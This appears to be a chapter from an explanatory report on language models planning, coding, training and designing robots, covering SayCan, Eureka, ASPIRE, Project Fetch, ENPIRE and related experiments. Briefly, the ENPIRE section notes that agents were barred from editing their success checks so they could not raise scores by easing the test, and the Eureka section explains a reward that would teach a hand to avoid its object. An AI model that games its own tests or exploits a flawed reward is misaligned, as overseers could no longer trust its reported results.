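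Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions, some of which needed ten or more steps. In a copy of the kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan planned 84% of them correctly and the robot completed 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. When the instructions went straight to the network that moved the arm, with no language model, the robot completed none. With the same robot and skills, replacing an older language model with a newer one raised the completion rate from 61% to 74%.

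Good planning couldn't make up for weak skills, however. SayCan planned all 21 requests involving drawers correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. People had also done a lot of work to produce the skills, including watching videos of the robot's attempts and recording which succeeded.

### Writing programs that call ready-made functions

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write short programs instead of choosing from a list. If someone told the robot to keep moving a cup to the right until it was past the plate, the program might be:

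```
while position("cup").x < position("plate").x:
    place("cup", position("cup") + (0.05, 0))
```

The function `position` finds an object in the camera image, and `place` picks the object up and puts it down at a given point. The loop moves the cup five centimetres at a time and checks its position before each move. The language model writes the loop and the arithmetic, but people have to supply the two functions.

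Liang and colleagues compared such programs with CLIPort, a neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, in a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls. On familiar tasks that required precise placement, CLIPort succeeded 97% of the time and the programs 89%. But when both the instructions and the details were new, CLIPort almost never succeeded, while the programs succeeded 62% of the time on placement tasks and 80% of the time on tasks with many steps. The language model could handle a new instruction without any new robot data.

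A program like this can do only what its functions allow. No combination of `position` and `place` could push a plug into a car door, because neither function controls force.

### How a reward function goes wrong

Reinforcement learning can produce movements too fast or intricate to write as a series of separate moves, but someone has to write the reward function, which is hard even for experts. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

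One of their examples is a reward that GPT-4 wrote for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In simplified notation, the first version was

r = e^(−20θ) + d

where θ measures how far the object is from the target orientation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the distance in metres from the object to the nearest fingertip. The first term rises towards 1 as the object approaches the target. The second was presumably meant to keep the fingers close, but it rewards the hand for moving them away.

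If θ is 0.2, a hand earns about 0.05 with a fingertip 3 cm from the object's centre and about 0.17 with all its fingers 15 cm away. Early in training, the hand would therefore learn to avoid the object instead of turning it.

GPT-4 later replaced d with e^(−10d), which is about 0.74 at 3 cm and 0.22 at 15 cm, so staying close now gives a higher reward. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As printed, this penalty is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks almost to zero at higher speeds. Eureka can miss a flaw like this because it scores a reward by how well the trained policy does the task, not by whether each term makes sense.

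### Eureka: rewards improved by trial and error

Eureka automates the trial and error:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that list what it can measure, such as fingertip positions.
2. It writes 16 reward functions.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in simulation with each of them.
4. A success score written by people, such as whether the object reached its target, ranks the policies.
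5. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka runs five rounds in each search and repeats the search five times, so it can try up to 400 reward functions for one task. The summary in step 5 is important because a success score alone doesn't show which term of the reward function to change. On one set of nine tasks, leaving the details about each term out of the summary lowered the average result by 28.6%.

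Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged robots, drones and pairs of human-like hands. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%). The average improvement was 52%, on a scale that adjusts for the tasks' different units.

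The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage in one way, because people had tuned the learning settings to suit the human-written rewards. But Eureka could also make hundreds of attempts to raise the score used in the comparison, and the human designers may have made far fewer. The result shows that GPT-4 with a great deal of computing could replace a tedious part of an expert's work, but not that it understood robots better than the experts did.

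With Eureka, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen rapidly through its fingers, a skill that was new at the time. Ma and colleagues first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then to follow the sequence needed for spinning. A hand trained on spinning from the start never completed a cycle.

People may not prefer the behavior that scores highest. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe what to change, and GPT-4 then revised the reward based on that feedback. The new gait was slightly slower, but most of the 20 volunteers preferred it to the one with the best score.

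Later systems try to make the search more efficient. Eureka's summaries contain only numbers, whereas the system in *RDA* (2026) examines the robot's movements to find out what went wrong. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidate rewards in a tree and concentrates on the promising branches. Each new reward still needs its own training run. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids this by having a model rewrite the robot's control program after every attempt. This takes much less computation but gives worse results on tasks that benefit from long training.

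### From simulation to a real robot dog

Eureka's policies had run only in simulation, where a robot can strain its motors without breaking them. In *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a policy Eureka had trained for a small four-legged robot could not make the real robot walk at all.

DrEureka makes two changes. It tells GPT-4 to include terms for safe, smooth movement in the reward, and it has GPT-4 choose how to vary friction, weight, motor strength and other conditions in the simulation. Varying these conditions is a common way to narrow the simulation-to-reality gap. If the variations are too small, the policy fails on the real robot, and if they are too large, it may learn nothing useful.

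To find sensible limits, DrEureka takes a policy trained in the ordinary simulation and changes one physical quantity at a time until the policy stops working. GPT-4 then picks which quantities to vary and how much, within those limits. It did this 16 times, and Ma and colleagues tried all 16 resulting policies on the real robot:

| Result on the real robot | Human design | DrEureka, average | DrEureka, best |
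|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walking speed (target 2 m/s) | 1.32 m/s | 1.66 m/s | 1.83 m/s |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand for 20 seconds | 3.2 radians | 4.7 radians | 9.4 radians |

The averages are the fairer comparison, because finding the best policy required trying them all on the robot. The average policy for the hand also dropped the cube after about 16 seconds, while the human design held it for the full 20.

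When GPT-4 chose the variations without the measured limits, 15 of the 16 walking policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous, and the average speed was only 0.09 m/s. GPT-4 needed measurements of what this particular policy could tolerate as well as general knowledge of physics.

DrEureka then trained the robot to walk on top of a yoga ball, a task for which no human design existed. The simulator couldn't model the soft, bouncy ball accurately. Even so, the real robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person who could catch it. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes.

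### Agents that debug their own robot programs

Language models have become much better at writing code since *Code as Policies*. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human experts on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object between two arms. The experts' programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched this on its first try. However, the experts, unlike the models, had been able to run and correct their programs before the test.

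Fu and colleagues built a system that gave models several attempts, descriptions of what had changed in the scene, and a library of functions taken from earlier successful programs. It matched or beat the experts on four of the seven tasks. On a separate task, finding and picking up a radio, it succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 36% for the human-written program.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Nvidia developed with several universities, goes further by keeping what it learns from each repair. Its coding agent writes a robot program, runs it, and receives a log of every step, including camera images, planned movements and error messages.

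In one simulated trial, the robot could see a radio on a table but did not approach it. The log showed that the camera had located the radio correctly. The program had set the robot's target position too close to the table, inside the motion planner's collision margin, so the planner did not move the robot. The agent added a routine that tried approaching from other directions, and the robot then picked up the radio.

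The agent then wrote down a general lesson, to try other directions when the planner keeps failing near an obstacle. ASPIRE adds a lesson like this to its library only after a second agent reproduces the success. These "skills" are notes and code fragments for future agents to read, unlike the trained movements in SayCan. If repairs stop helping, ASPIRE tries several very different programs and continues from the best ones.

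Lu and colleagues first ran ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. They tested it on short tabletop tasks in which objects had moved or the instructions had changed, using layouts it hadn't practised on. Without the detailed logs or the search for different programs, it succeeded 14% of the time. Adding the logs raised this to 62%, and adding the search as well raised it to 72%. ASPIRE succeeded 92% of the time at passing an object between two arms, compared with 20% for the system from *CaP-X*. On longer tasks that it had to attempt without debugging, ASPIRE succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for the *CaP-X* system.

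A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the average to 99% across 80 tabletop tasks. The simulator and the robot functions were the same, so the improvement came from the language model. On one group of these tasks, producing a working program cost about $18 per task.

Better models sometimes worked around the limits of the same gripper by finding a new way to use it. In one task, the robot had to put a book under a shelf that was too low for the gripper to fit under while holding the book upright. Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Opus 5.5 wrote a program that knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked 68% of the time.

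ASPIRE's lessons also helped on a real two-armed robot that was different from the simulated one. Another model, GPT-5.5, wrote and debugged the programs with and without a lesson learned in simulation. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, so they measure how much work the debugging took:

| Task | Successes without the lesson | Successes with it | Tokens without (millions) | Tokens with (millions) |
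|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20/20 | 20/20 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| Lift a drink can | 13/20 | 19/20 | 61.9 | 6.6 |
| Open or push a drawer | 0/20 | 11/20 | 334.9 | 81.7 |

These savings are large, but a robot that fails a drawer task nine times in 20 is far below the 99% reliability that Figure's robot needed at BMW.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, later used the same real robot to solve two Rubik's Cubes. It gave up on the first cube it tried after 51 minutes, then solved one in 39 minutes and another in 77. The last cube took longest because it needed 25 turns instead of five, but the average time per turn had fallen from 17 minutes to three. At $2.89 per turn, using the model for that cube cost about $72.

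Much of this cost arises because the language model keeps running while the robot moves. In *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), agents using GPT-6 Astra practise two-handed tasks and then produce a fixed program, which runs without a language model. Finished programs can also generate demonstrations for training vision-language-action models, as they do in HarnessPAI, a system described in *RoboHarness* (2026).

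### What people still supplied

These experiments show that AI can do part of a robot engineer's job, sometimes better than the engineers it was compared with. It can write and revise rewards, choose how to vary a simulation, and find and fix faults in a control program. This supports the premise that an AGI would be good at robotics research, but in most of the experiments, people had already done other difficult parts of the job. They supplied the simulator, learning method and success score for Eureka, and the functions for seeing and moving for ASPIRE. On the real robot, a person also scrambled the cube, gave the agent initial guidance and reset the scene between attempts.

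Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, measured how much some of this help matters. Agents could control a simulated robot directly, write a program or train a policy. On 391 difficult tasks, the success rate of GPT-6 Astra depended heavily on what it had access to:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| The robot's sensors, usually with no second chances | 28% |
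| Sensors and the exact position of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| Sensors, exact positions and unlimited resets | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

A reset returns the simulation to an earlier moment, so an agent that drops a part can try again from just before the mistake. This isn't possible in most workplaces. A company could build practice areas where people or other robots put everything back, but each attempt would take real time and could damage the equipment.

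Resets helped most with precise work. GPT-6 Astra had failed 91 tasks at a stage that required precision, such as a tight fit. It solved 19% of them on an ordinary second attempt, 21% when it knew the exact position of every object, and 36% when it could use resets. Knowing the positions hardly helped, so the agent seems to have needed practice more than better perception.

Fast movement may require a trained policy as well as a good program. In one experiment, agents played simulated football by controlling two humanoids joint by joint. In one version, they received a graphics processor, a reinforcement learning library and an example of how to train a policy. With the simulation paused while they thought, they trained policies in 10 of 12 attempts and won three matches. Without that help, they wrote the walking movements by hand and lost or drew all 12 matches. The two versions differed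 in several ways, so it is unclear which kind of help was decisive.

Some human help is becoming less necessary. In *CaP-X*, success rates fell when models had to build their programs from simpler functions. But in *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra did well on kitchen tasks with only basic access to the robot and its sensors. Extra tools for recognising objects and planning grasps helped most of the other models, but they helped GPT-6 Astra little and occasionally made it worse.

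Agents have also started to build the tests. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), an agent first builds the simulated task and the program that judges success, then applies a version of Eureka's method. People had supplied both the task and the program for the original Eureka. This saves work, but if the agent misunderstands the task, the same mistake could affect both the reward and the test.

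Even a correct test can leave out conditions that the robot will meet later. *RLE-Bench* gave agents four hours to train vision-language-action models, with a service that measured their progress. In 29 of 36 sessions, the final model was better than the first one measured. When the final test resembled the practice tests, scores on the two were within five points of each other. When the final test added disturbances that the agents hadn't seen, scores fell by 19 points on one set of tasks and 41 on another. Several agents had invented their own disturbances to prepare, but none eliminated the drop.

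## Experiments in which AI agents operate robots and run robot research

Agents that work in simulation skip the tedious step of getting an unfamiliar machine to respond at all. Since 2025, researchers have also tested language models on real robots, where the models first served as assistants and later worked on their own.

### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in August 2025 with eight of the company's employees, none of whom had much experience with robots. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet. Each team had to get its robot to bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass, first by steering it and eventually by programming it to fetch the ball on its own.

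The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and getting data from the robot's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest way to connect because of wrong information online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. It was faster at some later tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot, but its program showed the driver only occasional still pictures, while the program written with Claude streamed video.

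Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. The Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but couldn't push it home.

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, published in June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a team. A researcher connected the laptop to the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

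These differences are large, but the experiment was very small, with two teams on one day and three trials of the model. The teams were also beginners who spent much of their time working out which software to use. A roboticist who already knew this robot might have been nearly as fast as Opus 4.7.

The robot's own software controlled its walking, so the programs only had to send commands such as "forward at one metre per second for five seconds". Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks tested low-level control, such as developing a policy for the motors.

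Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there. People had managed this with the handheld controller after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot's body and walking software were good enough for the task. Ilie and colleagues think Opus 4.7 could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software.

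### How much of the movement the model controls

A language model can operate a robot at several levels, from setting the force at every joint to telling a walking robot where to go. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) compared these levels in simulation, using Unitree's G1 humanoid and the type of robot dog from Project Fetch.

| What the model supplied | What other software did | Result by July 2026 |
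|---|---|---|
| The force at each joint, step by step | Paused the simulation while the model thought | The best models balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds |
| A control program | Ran the program at full speed | More models balanced the robot dog |
| A reward function and training setup | Trained a policy for up to four hours | Newer models trained better policies |
| Directions and speeds | Moved the legs, using a ready-made walking policy | Models completed simple routes but got lost on harder ones |

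With the first three methods, no model got the humanoid off the floor. Pausing the simulation also made the joint-by-joint test much easier than it would be in reality. Controlling the legs in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds.

Even a robot arm fixed to a table was hard for the models to control. When they chose each movement of the gripper themselves, the best model completed only 5.5% of a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Much of the difficulty was judging position. On ten of the tasks, one model's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could point a cursor at an object in the camera image and get back its name and distance.

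Berman and colleagues also had language models supervise a vision-language-action model, accepting or changing each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, supervision made the results worse because the language models changed good movements. On three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could never complete alone, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded. A capable planner may therefore help most when the faster policy it supervises faces an unfamiliar task, provided that the planner does not intervene on familiar ones.

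### Ten tasks for a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a harder test from November, with newer models. Each model controlled a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practiced each of ten tasks five times, and afterward could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task ten times in new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details, such as the melody to play on the toy piano.

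OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2. About half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes came from three tasks that it completed every time: playing the piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. No model managed to load a dishwasher, and together they got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts. No model left any laundry in the washing machine.

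The models controlled the robot by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis calls this direct control, but ready-made software almost certainly kept the robot balanced. Even the weakest model walked it to the goal in every navigation attempt. Four months earlier, Berman and colleagues had found that no model could control the same humanoid without a pretrained policy, and it's unlikely that every model here had learned to write a balance controller in five practice attempts. The 61 successes are good evidence that a language model can decide where a humanoid should go and what its hands should do, but little evidence that it can keep one balanced.

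### Rapid progress at a high price

Language models have also quickly improved at controlling real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which models use a two-armed robot for 16 tasks and attempt each 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

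These models can specify exactly where the gripper should go without a robot-specific model to work out the movement, which most earlier language models could not do. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports a small test of this by the data company Toloka. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it chose movements from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. When it had only text descriptions and had to choose from a list of ready-made movements, the approach SayCan relied on in 2022, it succeeded 25% of the time, even though that test was simpler.

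In simulated tests described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general-purpose models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to one of those policies at physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Several failures occurred because the models lacked knowledge of how to hold objects. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both hands once someone told it to use the handles.

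The models are also very slow. GPT-6 Astra stops for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, said that "currently it's not very useful". Zeyu Shen, a student at Princeton, pointed out that the model is far too large to run on board a robot, which would need a smaller model in case the internet connection failed.

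Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully succeeded one time in ten on the hardest tasks in one set of real-robot tests. Each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, most of which went on failed attempts. If progress continued for a year at the pace it had kept since September, the model would succeed about nine times in ten, and each success would take three minutes and $12 of computing. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would succeed about a quarter of the time.

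Even at $12, three minutes of robot work would cost as much as 36 minutes of work by an American labourer, who earns about $20 an hour. Playground's projection does not account for the fact that prices per token have usually fallen. For now, though, the cost makes a language model that directs every movement a poor substitute for a worker, however well it does in tests.

### Does general ability bring robot skill?

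People who expect AGI to operate robots well assume that general intelligence carries over to robot control, and there is decent evidence that some of it does. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and that the gains in Project Fetch came from general improvement. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding skill and skill at controlling robots.

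GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models, scored 382 points higher on Playground's index than its coding ability predicted. A gain of that size multiplies a model's odds of beating a rival in the same test by about nine. General intelligence scores didn't explain the gap either. Playground believes that AI companies have started to train their models specifically for robots, although public results can't confirm this.

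If Playground is right, the most recent jump is weaker evidence of what an AGI could do without such training. It would still support expectations of quick progress, because a few months of attention to robots would have produced more improvement than the whole previous year. An AGI's developers could presumably do the same, or have the AGI do it.

### ENPIRE's robots train themselves

An AI that acts as a researcher can train a small, fast policy to control a robot, so that it doesn't have to direct every movement itself. Coding agents did this on real robots in June 2026, in a system from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley.

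In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built eight identical stations. Each had two robot arms with simple grippers, several cameras, a computer with one graphics card, and its own coding agent. The agents worked on four main tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position, putting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and cutting the tail off a zip tie with scissors.

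One of ENPIRE's four modules, the environment module (EN), replaces the person who would normally watch each trial, judge it and put everything back. People help set it up. For the zip-tie check, they recorded a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the check had to be. The agent then wrote a program to tell success from failure. It could test the program on those recordings but not train it on them. For the pins, the program combines the camera image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of force.

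The agent also writes the code that resets the task. For the graphics card, the robot finds the card, pulls it out of its slot, checks the grip and carries it back to a starting position. Resets often stop just before the hardest part of the task, so that the robot spends its time practising that part. Once the checking and resetting code works, the agents can run it but can't change it, so they can't raise their scores by making the test easier.

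In the policy improvement module (PI), the agent reads research papers, thinks of a change and edits the training code. It can copy demonstrations, use reinforcement learning, write a control program by hand or combine these. The rollout module (R) runs the resulting policy on the robot and records video, movements and scores. The policy chooses a movement 30 times a second, and simpler controllers adjust the joints 100 times a second. The gripper's force is limited, so a bad attempt made while nobody is watching stalls instead of breaking something.

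The evolution module (E) connects the stations. Each agent tries its own ideas and shares its code through Git, which tracks changes to code. Agents copy what worked elsewhere and drop what didn't. In one run on the pin task, they tried 86 ideas over a few hours. The most valuable new idea was to penalise the policy during reinforcement learning for straying too far from the demonstrations, which raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later changes, such as processing training data in smaller batches, added about a point each.

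Agents could also pass on what they had learned. After the pin task, they wrote a summary of what had worked, and agents given this summary reached a high success rate at seating the graphics card.

### What the 99% success rate measures

ENPIRE's policies reached a 99% success rate, but each trial allowed up to eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of them would reach 99% within eight, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. They aren't independent, because the robot can see what went wrong and correct it. Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from mistakes is part of being reliable, but on a production line, a robot that needed several tries could easily miss its cycle time.

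On the pin task, agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. This is a demanding target for a laboratory, but a policy that succeeds 95% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of meeting it in any 50 attempts, and the agents could keep testing until they met it. Showing with reasonable confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row.

Real robots were also much harder to control than simulated ones. Three coding agents, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot, tried to write control programs for pushing the T-shaped block. All three succeeded in simulation, two of them within about two hours, but only one succeeded on the real robot. Friction and contact varied from trial to trial and from robot to robot, so a change that seemed to help once might not help again. For the later tasks, Xiao and colleagues encouraged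 the agents to train neural networks as well as write programs.

These failures matter for the forecast that AI would solve robotics quickly, because AI researchers would do much of their work in simulation. Still, the agents succeeded at other real tasks within hours, and on the pins they reached a 100% success rate faster than a leading method in which a person helps the robot learn.

### Eight robots, less than three times the speed

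Adding robots made the research faster, but the speedup was much smaller than the increase in robots. The block task took about five hours with one robot and one agent and about two hours with eight of each, so total robot time rose from about five hours to about 16. The same increase cut the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

Under Amdahl's law, a 2.5-fold gain from eight robots would mean that 31% of the work couldn't be divided among them. On that rough estimate, even a thousand robots would need more than an hour and a half for the block task. A larger research problem might divide better, since there would be more separate ideas to test.

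Robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. With more stations, each robot spent even less of its time working, because the agents spent more time reading one another's results. The agents' token use also rose faster than the size of the fleet, with a sharp increase between four and eight stations. A team of eight produced successful policies sooner but used far more computing for each one.

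A faster, cheaper AI would reduce much of this waste. Robots would spend less time waiting for an AGI that thought ten times as fast. The experiment therefore supports the idea that faster AI researchers would speed up work on control, at least until physical trials took up most of the time.

It is weaker evidence that AI would invent the better training methods that Aschenbrenner thinks robotics needs. The agents started from a training system that people had built, and they did not change the robot. They mostly combined and adjusted methods from published papers, which is useful work that human researchers also spend a lot of time on. But tuning reinforcement learning until a robot can put pins into holes is far from finding a method that lets a robot learn any new job from a few examples.

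### Work that nobody can reset or score

ENPIRE, like Eureka and ASPIRE, depends on cheap repetition with a clear score. Many real jobs offer neither repetition nor a score.

To reset a task, a robot has to undo what it has done. It can pull a pin out of a hole, but it can't make a fried egg raw again or take plaster back off a wall. Resetting also takes robotic skill, so an agent that can't yet handle wet laundry can't take it out of the machine and put it back on the chair for the next attempt.

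Scoring is easiest when success is visible within seconds. A camera can show whether a zip tie is through its loop, but not whether an electrical joint will come loose in a year. For a request such as "tidy the kitchen", people disagree about what counts as done. A better AI model might be able to judge from a photograph whether the result is what the household wanted. The robot's policy would then be trained on the model's mistakes too, unless someone checked its judgements against people's, as Xiao and colleagues did with their labelled recordings.

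The models failed the dishwasher and laundry tests almost every time despite automatic scoring and practice attempts, so a clear score isn't enough by itself. They had only five attempts, compared with hours in ENPIRE, so longer training might have helped. Berman and colleagues found a limit to how much practice helps when models had to plan a route from a map and then walk it without a camera. A few practice runs were enough for an easy corridor, but the two strongest models never finished a hard course, even after 20 runs.

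One way to extend ENPIRE's approach would be to divide a long job into short steps and practise each one separately. The steps would have to be extremely reliable, because a job with ten steps that each succeeded 99% of the time would succeed only about 90% of the time, unless the robot noticed and fixed its mistakes. Someone would also have to notice when a job that looked finished wasn't.

This method suits factory work best because a production line brings an identical part every minute or two, so nobody has to reset the task between attempts, and many lines already inspect what they make. An agent could keep improving a policy while the robot worked and share the result with every similar station. The method is least suited to repairs, where a failed attempt can add to the damage. A robot could practise on broken machines in a workshop, but if it found an undocumented corroded valve in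 a customer's boiler, it would have to get the repair right without a reset.

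## Designing robot hardware and the time physical tests take

People had already designed the robots used in ENPIRE and the other experiments on control. Researchers have also used AI to design robot bodies. A computer can now produce a design in seconds or minutes, but someone still has to build and test it.

### A walking robot designed in 30 seconds

For about two decades, most attempts to automate robot design used evolutionary algorithms, which generate random designs, keep the best ones and vary them. Most variations don't improve the design, so the search can take thousands or even millions of simulated robots. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that needed only ten simulated robots.

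Their program starts with a soft rectangular body, 20 cm by 14 cm, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. A simulator calculates the body's forward speed v. It also calculates how v would change if each hole or muscle were slightly different. The program then adjusts all of these features x at once:

x_new = x + α × ∂v/∂x

where ∂v/∂x is the change in speed for a small change in each feature, and α sets the size of the adjustment.

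Nine rounds of adjustment took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. Holes moved and merged until the material between them formed legs, and the simulated robot went from barely moving to covering half its body length a second. Across 100 random starting bodies, the final speed averaged 0.45 body lengths a second when the program could change both the shape and the muscles, 0.31 when it could change only the shape, and 0.08 when it could change only the muscles, so most of the gain depended on changing the shape.

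Matthews and colleagues built one of the designs by casting two silicone halves in 3D-printed moulds and sealing them together. Two pulses of air a second inflated hollow muscles inside the body. The robot moved significantly farther than one built from an unoptimised design. However, they had coated the robot and the floor in cornstarch to match the simulator's friction, and rails kept the robot on a straight path. They also warn that the method may not extend easily to metal parts and rotary motors, which most useful robots have.

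### Modular robots that walked outdoors

Two years later, some of the same researchers avoided these problems by having a computer arrange parts that people had designed. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), each part is a leg made of two rods joined by a sphere, which contains a motor, a battery and a small computer. The legs bolt together at 18 points, so five of them can form about 100 billion different bodies.

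A neural network compressed these possibilities into eight numbers. A search program then chose promising combinations to simulate, and reinforcement learning trained a walking policy for each one. Yu and colleagues assembled three of the resulting designs, with three, four and five legs. The policies had been trained only on flat simulated ground, but the robots walked over uneven brick, grass, gravel, sand and mud without further training. The three-legged robot sometimes flipped over on slippery leaves but could right itself.

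This is better evidence that simulated designs can work in ordinary conditions. But people had already done much of the mechanical engineering when they designed the leg, and walking is much less demanding on a robot's body than handling objects.

### Language models as mechanical designers

A language model can start a robot design from a description of the job instead of a fixed kit of parts. In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 design robots that bend along their whole length, like an elephant's trunk, when motors pull on cables called tendons. When GPT-5 wrote a complete design in one attempt, almost none of its design files produced a stable robot in simulation.

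Chen and colleagues then added a loop in which a simulator tested each design and reported problems such as self-collisions or motors that had no effect. GPT-5 could revise a design up to eight times. Each design cost $0.73 on average and took about nine minutes. With this loop, 96% of the designs passed the feasibility check. After reinforcement learning, about 27% could do their task. The success rate was 79% for pushing a button, 33% for simple grasping and 7% for opening drawers. None of the designs for brushing a wall with controlled force succeeded.

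The team 3D-printed three of the best designs, all for grasping or catching, and they worked much as they had in simulation. The comparison was only visual and included no success rates. All three had a large base with room for motors. Some other designs that succeeded in simulation were impossible to build because their tendons passed through parts of the body or their motors were unrealistically powerful for their size.

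Newer models can design more complicated mechanisms. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models short requests for 46 kinds of device, including a gripper, a door latch and an alarm clock. The models produced computer-aided design (CAD) files, which describe parts precisely enough for a machine to make them, and tested the devices in simulation. Each model had one three-hour attempt at each device.

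Together, the four models solved 34 of the 46 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 22. Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest of the four, solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks. All four models did worst on tasks that depended on contact, such as parts sliding, locking or gripping, and robot hands depend heavily on contact. Zhang and colleagues also printed several prototypes, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-powered timer, and filmed them working, but did not measure their reliability.

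In *LMBuild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 AI systems to build objects from a name and a picture, and found a similar weakness. The leading models nearly always made structurally sound objects, but often left out working parts or made joints that moved incorrectly. They did much better when the request explained what the parts should do.

### New skins and muscles

All of these designs use existing materials and motors. Inference Magazine argues that robots would need new kinds of hardware before they could do every human task, and that superintelligent AI couldn't produce it by thinking alone. Its main reason is that a new robot hand, unlike a new AI model, has to handle real objects before anyone knows whether it works. People dispute whether industry needs better hands, but the argument about testing applies to any part that has to be invented.

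The £94 million *Robot Dexterity* programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is based on the view that robot bodies have fallen behind advances in computing. One team it funds is making an electronic skin that combines a material whose conductivity changes with pressure with sensors for stretching and temperature. Another team measures touch through changes in a magnetic field.

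Other teams want to replace electric motors, which work poorly and tend to waste power as heat when they are small enough to fit in a finger. One proposed artificial muscle has layers of liquid droplets between electrodes, and a current squeezes the droplets so that the stack grips. Another uses a rubbery material that contracts when current runs through it, but it needs a very high voltage, which the team is trying to reduce. Some projects use magnets or clutches so that robots need fewer gearboxes. If they succeed, they could ease the shortage of precision reducers that limits humanoid production.

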